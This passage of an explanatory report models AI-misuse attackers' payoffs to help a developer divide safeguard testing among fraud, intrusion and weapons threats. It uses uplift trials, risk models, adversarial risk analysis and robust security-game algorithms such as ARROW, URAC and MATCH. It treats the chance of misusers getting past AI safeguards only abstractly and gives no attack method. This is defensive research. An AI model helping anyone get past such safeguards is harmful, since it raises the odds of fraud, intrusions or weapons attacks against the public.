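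An attacker's gain differs from the harm done because much of the damage from an attack benefits nobody. A ransomware gang collects the ransom, but its victim also loses working days and pays for repairs. Harm is a better guide to gain when the attacker wants to cause harm. Even then, an attacker who mainly wants publicity may get it from an attack that does little damage.

### How much the AI helps

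Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without AI. They can measure changes in the chance of success and in the time a task takes, which are two of the quantities a payoff needs. If AI raises the chance of success from $p_0$ to $p_1$ and lowers the total cost from $C_0$ to $C_1$, its value to an attacker is

$$(p_1-p_0)\,G + (C_0-C_1).$$

The absolute change in the chance of success therefore matters more than the ratio, although studies often emphasise the ratio. For a weapons attempt with a gain of 20, doubling the chance of success from 1% to 2% adds only 0.2 to the expected payoff, while doubling it from 25% to 50% adds 5.

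The unaided success rate also limits how far testing can reduce an attacker's chance of success. If an attacker gets past the safeguards with probability $s$ and otherwise proceeds without the AI's help, the overall chance of success is $s\,p_1 + (1-s)\,p_0$. Testing can lower $s$, but if unaided attackers succeed 10% of the time, it cannot bring the overall chance below 10%.

The largest public trial of AI assistance in a physical laboratory found little effect on success. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Of the 77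 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

The trial is one of the best available measurements, but so few people finished that it can't rule out a meaningful benefit from AI. A statistical model that pooled results across tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The unaided success rate was 6.6%, so the interval implies a success rate with AI of about 4.5% to 15.5%. If a success were worth 20, as in the example, AI would change the expected payoff by between −0.4 and 1.8. At λ = 1, the odds of a weapons attempt against any other option would then be between two-thirds and six times what they would be without AI, roughly a ninefold range.

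The AI group did get further on 21 of 22 monitored steps. They also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, which suggests that AI can reduce effort even when it doesn't clearly raise the final success rate. But the participants received hourly pay and didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial can't show how long an unpaid attacker would persist or what the excluded steps would cost.

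The 2025 trial's results may also be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. In their tests, models from 2026 were more accurate. If bad advice held participants back as much as poor lab skills did, newer models could help novices considerably more. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that lab inexperience was never a reliable defence, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. A developer who set a high effort cost for weapons because of the trial should lower it as models improve.

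On computer-based tasks, the benefit was already large in 2025. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The AI models often did better on their own than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

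The two results are compatible, since answering questions is only part of a physical attack. A fourfold improvement in planning would do little for an attacker who then fails in the laboratory. But most of the work in a scam or a computer intrusion takes place on a computer, so computer-based tests should be a better guide to those attacks. There is little public evidence of this kind for cyberattacks. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares a single novice using AI with 29 contestants from an earlier hacking competition. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) follows 41 people at a live event, but it mainly describes how they worked with the AI and how their trust in it changed.

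These volunteers are not a random sample of attackers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on how to run such trials, says that a representative group is probably impossible to recruit. It matters especially that skilled attackers are missing. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents let experts test and refine far more biological designs than before. A 1.3-fold improvement adds two percentage points for someone who starts at 6.6%, but nine for someone who starts at 30%, so the same proportional help can change the payoff more for an expert than for a novice.

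### Risk models, market prices and expert judgement

Quantitative risk models cover the whole path from an attacker's decision to the damage. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each, the expected annual damage is

$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}.$$

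The models split the chance of success into steps such as gaining access and moving through a network. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time increased the total risk. Murray and colleagues present the figures as illustrations and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

A developer can take only some parts of a payoff from these models. Their estimates of success assume that attackers have full use of the AI's capabilities, so the developer still has to include the chance of getting past its safeguards. Their damage figures measure what victims lose, which may differ from what attackers gain. The number of attackers depends partly on payoffs, because people attack more when they expect to gain more, so treating it as fixed would mean assuming again that misuse occurs at a constant frequency. It would be better to use that number to check a choice model,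 which should predict roughly the number of attacks that already occur if its payoffs are reasonable.

Murray and colleagues found little public information on attackers' costs. Criminals don't publish their expenses, and those who reveal anything usually describe successful attacks. Victims often keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputations. Ransom payments can also change a lot from year to year, so even a good estimate may soon be out of date.

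Prices in criminal markets can fill some of this gap. If attackers regularly buy stolen passwords at a certain price, the passwords must be worth at least that much to them. The price of a substitute also limits how much the AI is worth to an attacker. Someone who can hire a person to write convincing scam messages for $200 wouldn't pay more than that for an AI that did the job equally well. FAR.AI's estimates of jailbreak costs, discussed earlier, also put part of the attacker's effort in dollars.

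Prices are weak evidence about motives other than money. They are most informative about people who are undecided at the going rate, since someone who buys might have been willing to pay ten times as much. Advertised prices may also be scams, or may have attracted no buyers. Prices could still be the best evidence available for fraud, which involves many transactions, but they may be almost useless for rare attempts involving weapons.

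Much of the rest has to come from expert judgement. Murray and colleagues used a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and then revise them separately. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each quantity, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. Each expert had to give about 50 such sets of answers for a single ransomware model.

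The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Gains and costs, like those quantities, have no such limit, so a developer should expect similar disagreement about them. Some experts also judged their own uncertainty poorly. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's would be sensible to give a wide range of plausible values, but the average correlation between a guess's distance from the others and the width of its range was only 0.38.

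Murray and colleagues also asked a language model to answer as five invented cybersecurity experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. The simulated experts' answers varied less than the humans' did. If a developer used simulated experts to save money, its payoff estimates could look precise only because one model produced them all.

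Hong and colleagues' trial is a rare check on human forecasts in this area. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so a large effect may have seemed likely. Experts who see high test scores can overestimate how much a model helps an attacker.

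Experts can also act as proxies for a particular kind of attacker and say what that attacker would prefer. Comparisons are easier to answer than direct questions about value. For example, an interviewer could describe a fraud with a 50% chance of success, then ask what chance of success would make an intrusion equally attractive to the attacker. With the payoffs in the example, the answer would be about 58%, because $0.58 \times 12 - 3 \approx 4$. The developer can turn several such answers into equations and solve them for the relative gains and costs.

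People who stand in for attackers may give answers that reflect their own values or a stereotype of the attacker. A former fraud investigator has seen how fraudsters weigh risk against money. Few people have comparable experience with someone planning a mass-casualty attack, so the developer should use wider ranges when estimating that attacker's costs and benefits.

### Simulating the attacker's decision

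This work will give the developer ranges instead of exact payoffs. *Captured by the Game* (2016), from the US national laboratory PNNL, describes an approach that represents a cyberattacker's payoff as a probability distribution. The distribution reflects uncertainty about the attacker's type, the state of the network, both sides' actions and how the network changes over time.

Adversarial risk analysis turns such distributions into a forecast of what the attacker will do. The defender draws one possible set of attacker values and beliefs, works out which option that attacker would choose, and repeats the process thousands of times. If $U_j^k$ is the payoff of option $j$ in draw $k$, the forecast for option $i$ is the share of the $K$ draws in which it comes out best:

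$$q_i = \frac{\#\{k : U_i^k \ge U_j^k \text{ for every } j\}}{K}.$$

Game theory's standard way to handle unknown payoffs is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, which requires both sides to start with the same beliefs about what type of opponent each might face. As *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) explains, adversarial risk analysis drops that assumption and uses only the defender's own beliefs. That makes it more realistic for a developer, who has no reason to think that fraudsters start with the same beliefs.

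*Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* (Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) gives a worked example in which a company worth €7 million chooses among ten levels of computer security, numbered 0 to 9. Each level costs €50,000 more than the last, and the chance that an attack succeeds falls from 50% at level 0 to 1% at level 9. An attack costs the attacker €30,000, a success earns €2 million, and a failure costs a further €0.5 million.

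If the company knows exactly how the attacker feels about risk, it chooses level 8, which is just enough to deter an attack. But when Ekin and colleagues varied the attacker's risk attitude and beliefs 10,000 times, level 8 was the best choice in only 25% of cases, while level 9 was best in 42%.

They then included this uncertainty in the decision. The attacker could be anywhere from indifferent to risk to strongly attracted to it, and could be somewhat wrong about the chance of success. With those distributions, attacking is worthwhile for about 40% of possible attackers at level 8, but only about 4% at level 9. The company now chooses level 9, which costs an extra €50,000, to avoid relying on a deterrent that works only if its estimate of the attacker is almost exactly right.

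The same reasoning changes the forecast for AI misuse. A perfectly rational attacker in the eight-week example never attempts a weapons attack if a success is worth 20 to them. Suppose the developer instead thinks every value from 10 to 30 is equally likely. The average is still 20, but the attacker prefers a weapons attempt to fraud if the value is above 28, so the developer should forecast a 10% chance of a weapons attempt. Expected harm before testing rises from 0.5 to about 10.5.

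The simulated attackers in this calculation make no mistakes, but the forecast is still spread across options, as it is under quantal response, because the developer is uncertain about the payoffs. If that uncertainty followed an independent Gumbel distribution for each payoff, the simulation would reproduce the logit formula. Adversarial risk analysis can use any other distribution, including one in which the payoffs are correlated. A developer can also allow for mistakes by having each simulated attacker choose according to quantal response instead of always choosing the best option.

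An expert who thinks attackers are numerous may also think they do a lot of damage, so Murray and colleagues drew all the values for each simulation from a single expert. Combining one expert's estimate of an attacker's gains with another's estimate of the costs could produce an attacker that neither expert considers plausible.

The defender needs to estimate the attacker's beliefs separately, because people act on the chance of success they expect. These beliefs sometimes include a guess about the defender's plans, as in level-k reasoning. The 2020 overview models one level of guessing at a time and stops when the defender has no information about the next. If refusals and jailbreaks have already made a developer's safeguards public, the developer may need to model only a few levels.

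The method also suits longer interactions. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) covers a sequence in which the defender installs controls, the attacker observes them and attacks, and the defender then recovers. An AI developer could recover by banning accounts and fixing the weakness. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies the method to employees who might betray their organisation, whose private motives the defender also has to estimate.

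Adversarial risk analysis doesn't check whether the distributions it uses are right. If the developer leaves out people who value a weapons attack for ideological reasons, the simulation will too, however many times it runs.

### Working backwards from choices

Inverse game theory starts with the choices and infers the payoffs behind them. A perfectly rational attacker gives little away. If 100 out of 100 attackers choose fraud, the developer learns that fraud is the best option, but its advantage over intrusion could be tiny or enormous. Noisy attackers reveal more, because under quantal response

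$$\lambda(U_i-U_j) = \ln\frac{q_i}{q_j}.$$

If 71 attackers choose fraud and 26 choose intrusion, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 1. At λ = 1, the payoff gap is therefore also about 1, as in the example.

An attacker's payoffs can be easier to infer when the attacker is boundedly rational, which Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) call the blessing of bounded rationality in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*. They proved that if a defender has $m$ possible actions and can see the attacker's exact choice probabilities, trying $m$ different defensive strategies is enough to recover all the payoff differences, however many options the attacker has. With perfectly rational attackers, known methods can need a number of observations that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

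A real defender sees individual choices instead of exact probabilities. If the attacker has $n$ options, the number of observations required then grows in proportion to

$$\frac{m\ln(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\epsilon^2},$$

where δ is the accepted chance of failure, ρ is the smallest probability of any choice, and ε is the permitted error in λ times the payoffs. The role of ρ is bad news for estimating severe misuse. At λ = 1, about 13 of every 1,000 attackers in the example choose weapons, enough for a rough estimate. At λ = 2 it takes more than 3,000 attackers to produce one expected weapons attempt.

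Very noisy choices are also uninformative, since an attacker who picks at random reveals nothing about payoffs. According to the formula, estimating payoffs to a given accuracy in the untested example takes the fewest observations when λ is about 0.6. It takes about eleven times as many at λ = 2 as at λ = 1. Some noise therefore helps, but a developer can't count on attackers' choices having the right amount.

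Wu and colleagues tested their method only on computer-generated games, because they couldn't get sensitive data from real security work. When they studied the effect of game size, they used 10 million simulated choices per game. A developer will observe far fewer choices, and only from the misuse it detects.

The defender also has to vary its strategy to learn gains and costs separately. Suppose the developer knows how many potential fraudsters make no attempt, a payoff of 0. Before testing, the logarithm of the odds of fraud against no attempt is 4. After four weeks of testing, it is 1.5. This gives two equations,

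$$\lambda(0.5\,G-C)=4, \qquad \lambda(0.25\,G-C)=1.5,$$

with the solution λG = 10 and λC = 1. If the developer can't count the people who stay away, it can compare fraud with another category whose defences haven't changed. It can then still find λG, but only the difference between the two categories' costs.

A developer could study how safeguards affect who attempts misuse by comparing models whose safeguards already differ, for example because a fix reached one model before another. Deliberately weakening weapons safeguards to find this out would be irresponsible. These comparisons work only if the same kinds of people are using both models.

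We can estimate only the product of λ and the payoffs from attackers' choices. An estimate of λG = 10 therefore fits both careful attackers with a small gain (λ = 10 and G = 1) and noisier attackers with a large gain (λ = 1 and G = 10). Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that λ is known, and cite laboratory estimates from 4 to 16 for payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. A developer who took λ = 8 from that range when the true value was 4 would estimate every payoff gap at half its real size.

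This ambiguity often doesn't matter for dividing testing time, because only the product of λ and the gain enters the calculation, so both explanations predict the same response to a given fall in the chance of success. It matters when the developer adds information from elsewhere. If the cost of a fraud rises by one unit, the odds of fraud against no attempt fall by a factor of about 3 when λ is 1, and by a factor of about 22,000 when λ is 10. Observing how misusers react to a known change in cost could therefore tell the two cases apart.

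Attackers' choices also depend on what they believe, not just on what they want. The equations above assume that fraudsters noticed their chance of success fall from 0.5 to 0.25. If they thought it had fallen only to 0.375, the same data would imply that λG is 20 and λC is 6. The developer would have underestimated the gain by half and the cost by a factor of six. To avoid these errors, it needs separate evidence of what attackers believed at the time, such as their discussions of which jailbreaks still worked.

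## How should effort be divided when the attacker's payoffs are uncertain?

Suppose the developer in the eight-week example has misjudged one payoff, and a successful weapons attack is worth 30 to the attacker instead of 20. If the developer spends all eight weeks on intrusion, a weapons attempt still has a 0.5 chance of success, so its expected payoff rises from 0 to 5. At λ = 1, its weight in the logit formula rises from 1 to $e^5 \approx 148$, and the share of attackers who choose it rises from 1.8% to 73%. Each weapons attempt causes an expected harm of 100, so the expected harm per attacker rises from 2.25 to about 73.

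The same mistake barely affects the plan that spends four weeks each on intrusion and weapons. That plan lowers the chance of success to 0.25, so the payoff from a weapons attempt rises only from −5 to −2.5. The share of attackers who choose weapons rises from 0.01% to 0.14%, and expected harm rises from 0.53 to 0.60. The attacker collects the gain only after a success, so halving the chance of success also halves the effect of any error in the estimated gain.

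*Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2017) points out that an algorithm's strategy can only be as good as the game it receives as input. Researchers have therefore developed several ways to choose a plan when the defender doesn't know the attacker's payoffs exactly.

### Averaging over the possible payoffs

A Bayesian game describes the unknown payoffs with a probability distribution, called a prior. If the developer gives probability $\pi_k$ to a set of payoffs $\theta_k$, and $J(x;\theta_k)$ is the expected harm of allocation $x$ under those payoffs, the developer solves

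$$\min_x \sum_k \pi_k\,J(x;\theta_k).$$

Suppose a weapons success is equally likely to be worth 10, 20 or 30, and the developer knows everything else. Minimising the average harm over these three values gives 0.1 weeks on fraud, 3.8 on intrusion and 4.1 on weapons, with an average harm of 0.55. Planning for the average value of 20 instead gives the earlier plan of 0.6, 4.3 and 3.1 weeks. The harm under that plan is 0.49, 0.51 or 0.96, depending on the true value, for an average of 0.65. The extra week on weapons lowers the average harm because the number of attempts grows exponentially with their payoff, so a value of 30 raises the harm much more than a value of 10 reduces it.

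Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013) found a similar problem with planning for average payoffs in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*. They compared several methods on 300 random games of each of three kinds, with the attacker's payoffs drawn from known distributions. Solving the game as if the average payoffs were exact performed poorly in every case. The attackers in these games were perfectly rational, so the problem isn't specific to quantal response.

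Averaging over possible payoffs is harder to compute than planning for one set. Finding the best plan is NP-hard when attackers are perfectly rational and come from a finite list of types, and Kiekintveld and colleagues knew of no exact algorithm for continuous distributions. In practice, the defender draws thousands of possible attackers, as in adversarial risk analysis, and looks for a plan that does well against the sample. That would be manageable for a developer with a few dozen threat categories.

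Choosing the prior is a bigger obstacle. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) argues that in counter-terrorism, choosing a prior can be nearly as difficult as estimating the payoffs themselves. The same is probably true of weapons misuse. If a weapons success were worth 50, a value to which the prior above assigns zero probability, the four-and-four plan would have an expected harm of 9.3.

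### Payoff intervals and the worst case

Kiekintveld and colleagues proposed a method that needs only a lowest and a highest value for each payoff. For a given plan, each target $i$ then has a lowest possible expected payoff $U_i^{\min}$ and a highest, $U_i^{\max}$. The attacker can always get at least

$$R = \max_i U_i^{\min},$$

so a perfectly rational attacker might choose any target with $U_i^{\max} \ge R$ and would never choose the others. The defender picks the plan that gives the best result if the attacker chooses the worst of these possible targets. Making the worst possible outcome as good as it can be is called maximin.

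The computer finds the plan with the same kind of yes-or-no search as the algorithms for noisy attackers, checking at each step whether the defender can guarantee a given result. Each target must either be acceptable to the defender if attacked, or be so unattractive that the attacker would never choose it. For each target, the computer finds which of these takes fewer resources, then adds up the resources and checks the total against the budget. It repeats this for each target that might set $R$. The method solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time that an exact method needed for 300.

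In 200 test games, planning for intervals left the defender only slightly worse off when the original payoffs were correct. The method also worked well as a shortcut for averaging over payoff distributions, with each distribution converted to an interval around its mean. It gave the best results when payoffs were uniformly distributed and was slightly behind a sampling method when they followed a bell curve. The researchers chose the interval width that worked best in each setting.

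This method still assumes a perfectly rational attacker, so it can protect the developer from its own errors about payoffs but not from the attacker's errors. Suppose the value of a weapons success lies anywhere from 10 to 30. An adapted version of the method gives about 4.5 weeks to fraud, 1.9 to intrusion and 1.6 to weapons, which is just enough to make fraud the attacker's best option across that range. This guarantees an expected harm of 0.23 against a perfectly rational attacker. But at a value of 30, the three categories are almost tied for the attacker, so the noisy attacker at λ = 1 chooses weapons almost a third of the time, and expected harm is about 24.

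Using the quantal response attacker inside the worst-case calculation solves this problem. A weapons attempt does more harm than any other, so the worst value in the interval is always 30. The best plan for that value allots no time to fraud, 3.4 weeks to intrusion and 4.6 weeks to weapons, and its expected harm is at most 0.58.

### Minimising regret

Maximin can waste resources where they do little good. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues illustrate this with three targets and one guard. If a target is attacked, the defender gets −7 at target 1, −6 at target 2 and −5 at target 3 without the guard, and −6, +5 and +3 respectively with it. The attacker's payoffs could be anywhere in the same wide intervals for all three targets. Maximin always guards target 1 because an unguarded attack there is the worst outcome for the defender, although the guard improves it by only 1. If the attacker then attacks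 target 2, the defender gets −6, when guarding that target would have given it +5.

That difference of 11 is the defender's regret, meaning the shortfall from the best plan in hindsight. For a developer, the largest possible regret of an allocation is

$$\max_{\theta}\Big[J(x;\theta)-\min_{x'}J(x';\theta)\Big],$$

and minimax regret chooses the allocation that makes this number smallest. In the three-target game, it has the guard spend 34% of the time at target 1, 44% at target 2 and 22% at target 3, which cuts the largest regret from 11 to 6.2.

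The same lesson applies to a category where testing does little to reduce the risk. If eight weeks of testing lowered the chance of a successful weapons attack from 0.5 to only 0.45, a developer who planned for the worst conceivable attacker would still spend all eight weeks on weapons, to reduce the worst-case loss from 100 to 90. A regret calculation would also include the intrusions that those weeks could have prevented.

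Here are the methods applied to the example, with the noisy attacker at λ = 1 and only the value of a weapons success unknown. The last row drops the upper limit on that value.

| Method | Weeks on fraud / intrusion / weapons | Harm if value is 10 | Harm if 20 | Harm if 30 | Largest regret for values of 10 to 30 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Assume the value is 20 | 0.6 / 4.3 / 3.1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
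| Average over 10, 20 and 30 | 0.1 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Maximin, 10 to 30 | 0 / 3.4 / 4.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Minimax regret, 10 to 30 | 0.3 / 4.0 / 3.7 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Maximin, no upper limit | 0 / 0 / 8 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.28 |

When averaging, maximin and minimax regret use the same range, the time they allocate to weapons differs by less than a week, and any of them is much safer than assuming a value of 20. A developer with a credible range doesn't need to spend long choosing between the three.

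### When the most severe category takes everything

The range affects the plan much more than the method does. If the upper limit rises from 30 to 50, the maximin plan moves to about 1.7 weeks on intrusion and 6.3 on weapons. At 80, almost all eight weeks go to weapons. With no limit, the worst case is an attacker who always attempts weapons, so all eight weeks go there, as in the earlier plan against an attacker who wants to maximize harm. Intrusion would then get time only if the developer had more than 17 weeks in total.

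In this example, minimax regret is less conservative than maximin mostly because the value has an upper limit. Within the bounded range, minimax regret gives weapons 3.7 weeks instead of 4.6. With no upper limit, minimax regret, like maximin, puts almost all eight weeks into weapons, because the regret from facing a determined weapons attacker can be larger than any regret about intrusion.

Some attackers, such as those who would die for their cause, may place no meaningful upper limit on the value of an attack. Averaging still gives a sensible answer because it accounts for how rare they are. Suppose one attacker in 100 would attempt weapons whatever the payoff, while the rest follow the original model. The plan with the least average harm then gives 2.8 weeks to intrusion and 5.2 to weapons. The developer has to defend the one-in-100 figure, but that may be easier than defending the claim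 that nobody values a weapons attack above 30.

### ARROW: regret with a noisy attacker

Finding the minimax-regret plan is easy with three categories and one unknown payoff, but harder with hundreds of targets that all have uncertain payoffs. Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues developed ARROW, the first algorithm for finding this plan against a noisy attacker, in *Making the most of Our Regrets*. They designed it for rangers who protect wildlife without knowing exactly how many animals live in each part of a park. The attacker follows SUQR, the rule that adds up weighted features of each target. The game is zero-sum, so misjudging the poacher's gain also means misjudging the park's loss.

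In one example, a defender has one guard for two targets. A successful attack gives the attacker a reward of 2 to 3 at target 1 and 5 to 7 at target 2. A failed attack brings a penalty of up to 2 at target 1 and 9 to 10 at target 2. The minimax-regret plan covers target 1 with probability 0.35 and target 2 with probability 0.65. The worst case for this plan is when the attacker's reward is 3 and penalty is 0 at target 1, and the reward is 5 and penalty is 10 at target 2. The defender then gets −0.14, while the best plan for those payoffs would have covered the targets with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.52 and earned 2.06. The regret is therefore 2.20, because the heavy coverage of target 2 drives most attackers to target 1, where catching them is worth less to the defender.

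ARROW cannot check every possible payoff, so it builds up a list of troublesome ones:

1. It draws some payoffs at random from the intervals and computes the best plan for each with PASAQ, the straight-line method described above.
2. It finds the plan with the smallest maximum regret over the payoffs on the list. This regret is a lower limit on the true answer, because the list is incomplete.
3. It searches for the payoffs that would make the defender regret this plan most, and adds them to the list.
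4. It repeats the last two steps until the search finds nothing worse.

The search in step 3 can miss the worst payoffs because it looks for local peaks in a function that may have many. In tests, though, starting the search from one point worked about as well after 40 rounds as starting it from 20. Replacing the search with 50 or 100 random payoffs led to much higher regret. A developer who tests a plan against a few random scenarios could therefore overestimate how robust it is.

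On simulated parks, ARROW's plans had significantly lower regret than maximin plans or minimax-regret plans for a perfectly rational attacker. ARROW also had lower maximum regret than the rangers' actual patrols in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, in all ten random sets of 50 square kilometres tested, with artificial uncertainty added to the animal counts. But the rangers weren't trying to minimise regret under this model, so the comparison doesn't show that ARROW would have saved more animals.

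*A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (Kouam, Rass and colleagues, 2026) also applies minimax regret beyond patrols, using it to choose among encryption methods when the defender doesn't know the attacker's budget. AI developers have the same problem, since a misuser may have a laptop or a data centre.

### Uncertainty about behaviour as well as payoffs

A developer is usually unsure about several things at once. *Stop the Compartmentalization* (Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe, 2014) combined three kinds of uncertainty that researchers had previously handled separately. First, the defender knows only an interval for each of the attacker's payoffs. Second, the defender may carry out its plan imperfectly, and the attacker may observe it imperfectly. Third, the attacker may not be fully rational. For a developer, imperfect execution could mean that a fix fails, and imperfect observation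 could mean that a misuser thinks an old jailbreak still works.

If the defender plans $x$, it may actually carry out any $\hat{x}$ in a set $H(x)$, and the attacker may respond with any probabilities $y$ in a set $\Psi(\hat{x})$. The defender solves

$$\max_x\;\min_{\hat{x}\in H(x)}\;\min_{y\in\Psi(\hat{x})}\;\sum_i y_i\,U_i^d(\hat{x}),$$

where $U_i^d$ is the defender's expected payoff from an attack on target $i$.

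The problem is hard because the attacker's possible responses depend on the plan. Many plans leave the attacker with the same set of possible responses, so the URAC algorithm groups those plans together. The problem is much simpler within each group, and a single mixed-integer program picks the best plan across all the groups.

In games with six targets and a small amount of every kind of uncertainty, URAC guaranteed the defender 0.19 points. The best of three methods that each handled one kind guaranteed −0.06, even though the researchers had tuned it for these games. Ignoring some of the uncertainty therefore left the defender worse off, but this comparison covers only the worst case, which URAC was built to improve. The full version of URAC took 85 seconds with nine targets. A faster version that assumes a rational attacker solved games with 320 targets in about 0.05 seconds.

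URAC's only assumption about rationality is that the attacker is at least as likely to choose a better option as a worse one. Every common form of quantal response satisfies this condition, called monotonicity, and the defender does not need to estimate λ. In the eight-week example, however, assuming only monotonicity leads back to the extreme plan. An attacker who picks all four options equally often is monotonic whatever the payoffs are, and would attempt weapons a quarter of the time. Guarding against that attacker means spending all eight weeks on weapons, and expected harm could still reach 7.6. Both results hold even if the developer knows every payoff exactly.

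Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe, in *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games*, suggest a narrower kind of uncertainty, in which each option's weight in the quantal response formula can lie anywhere between a lower and an upper limit. The defender plans for the worst combination of weights. The limits can be tighter where the defender has more data. Their short paper gives an algorithm with bounded error but no experiments.

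Suppose each weight in the example could be up to three times too high or too low. In the worst combination, weapons and any other unusually harmful option get three times their predicted weight, and the less harmful options get a third of theirs. Expected harm then rises from 0.53 to 0.82 under the four-and-four plan and from 2.25 to about 14 under the all-intrusion plan. A developer could use this calculation to check an existing plan without specifying a prior.

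### MATCH: limiting the damage from a deviation

The MATCH algorithm, described by Pita, John and colleagues in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, does not model the attacker's mistakes. It starts from the attacker's best option and limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker picks something else. The limit rises with how much the attacker gives up by doing so.

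In the developer's terms, let $U^*$ be the payoff from the attacker's best option and $h_j$ the expected harm from an attempt in category $j$. MATCH looks for the lowest level of harm $g$ that is at least the harm from the best option and satisfies

$$h_j-g\;\le\;\beta\,(U^*-U_j)\quad\text{for every category } j.$$

β sets how much extra harm the developer accepts for each unit of payoff the attacker gives up. At β = 0 the developer accepts none, so MATCH becomes maximin. When β is very large, the limit has no effect, and MATCH gives the standard plan for a perfectly rational attacker. For values in between, MATCH prevents a small mistake by the attacker from causing a large loss for the developer. MATCH is also much faster than BRQR, the search method for noisy attackers, because its problem contains only linear formulas and yes-or-no choices.

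Under the four-and-four plan, an attacker who chooses weapons instead of fraud gives up 9 units of payoff and raises expected harm from 0.5 to 50. The plan keeps $g$ at 0.5 only if the developer sets β to at least 5.5. At β = 1, MATCH would put all eight weeks into weapons. MATCH performed well at β = 1 in online games against people, but in those games both sides won and lost similar numbers of points. A developer who measures attackers' gains in dollars and public harm in deaths has no natural default for β, and has to choose it as carefully as it would choose λ.

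MATCH also assumes the attacker's payoffs are known. If the developer wrongly believes that a weapons attempt would earn the attacker 9 units less than fraud, it will allow too much harm from weapons attempts. The developer could combine MATCH with payoff intervals by applying its limit on harm at the most dangerous value in each interval.

### Risk that remains after everyone has chosen

A defender who averages over scenarios treats a plan with a harm of 10 in one scenario out of ten as no worse than one with a certain harm of 1, while a defender who uses maximin considers only the 10. Convex risk measures allow positions in between. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) introduces them for games in which unpredictable circumstances affect both sides' payoffs. Even a defender who knew the attacker perfectly would face this uncertainty, because a model's misuse might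 do much more damage during a war, for instance.

Sinha's main example is entropic utility. Written for harm instead of reward, it replaces the average of a harm $J_k$ that occurs with probability $\pi_k$ by

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\sum_k \pi_k\,e^{\theta J_k}.$$

This is close to the ordinary average when θ is near 0 and approaches the worst case as θ grows. It is equivalent to letting an opponent shift the probabilities towards bad scenarios, with a penalty that increases the further the opponent shifts them.

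A developer could also apply the formula to its own uncertainty about payoffs. Suppose a weapons success is worth 20 with probability 0.9 and 30 with probability 0.1. The all-intrusion plan then has an average harm of 9.3, but at θ = 0.1 the developer would consider it as bad as a guaranteed harm of about 50. For the four-and-four plan, both figures are 0.54. A developer who greatly fears disasters should therefore be willing to give up some average performance for a more reliable plan, and θ specifies how much.

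In Sinha's game the attacker also dislikes risk, so it may deliberately spread its attempts over several targets. Someone who saw only its choices could mistake this hedging for noise. Sinha proved that even an approximately optimal plan is NP-hard to compute in general, and developed two practical methods for finding good plans.

The most realistic test used 1,592 locations of elephants with GPS collars in Lobéké National Park, grouped into ten targets. More risk-averse poachers spread their attacks over more targets, and the best response was to concentrate patrols where elephants gathered most often. On later elephant data not used in planning, plans that accounted for risk did essentially no worse than ordinary ones. They did better in some settings with simple patrols, but made almost no difference with flexible patrols that could cover up to seven targets. Because the poachers were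 simulated, the test provides little evidence about how real attackers feel about risk.

### Which estimate is most worth improving

A developer can also spend some of its effort on better estimates of the attacker's payoffs. Security researchers call this payoff elicitation, and it usually means asking experts about particular targets. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues warn that reducing uncertainty for its own sake often fails to reduce the largest regret, so the developer should ask about payoffs for which a better estimate would change the plan.

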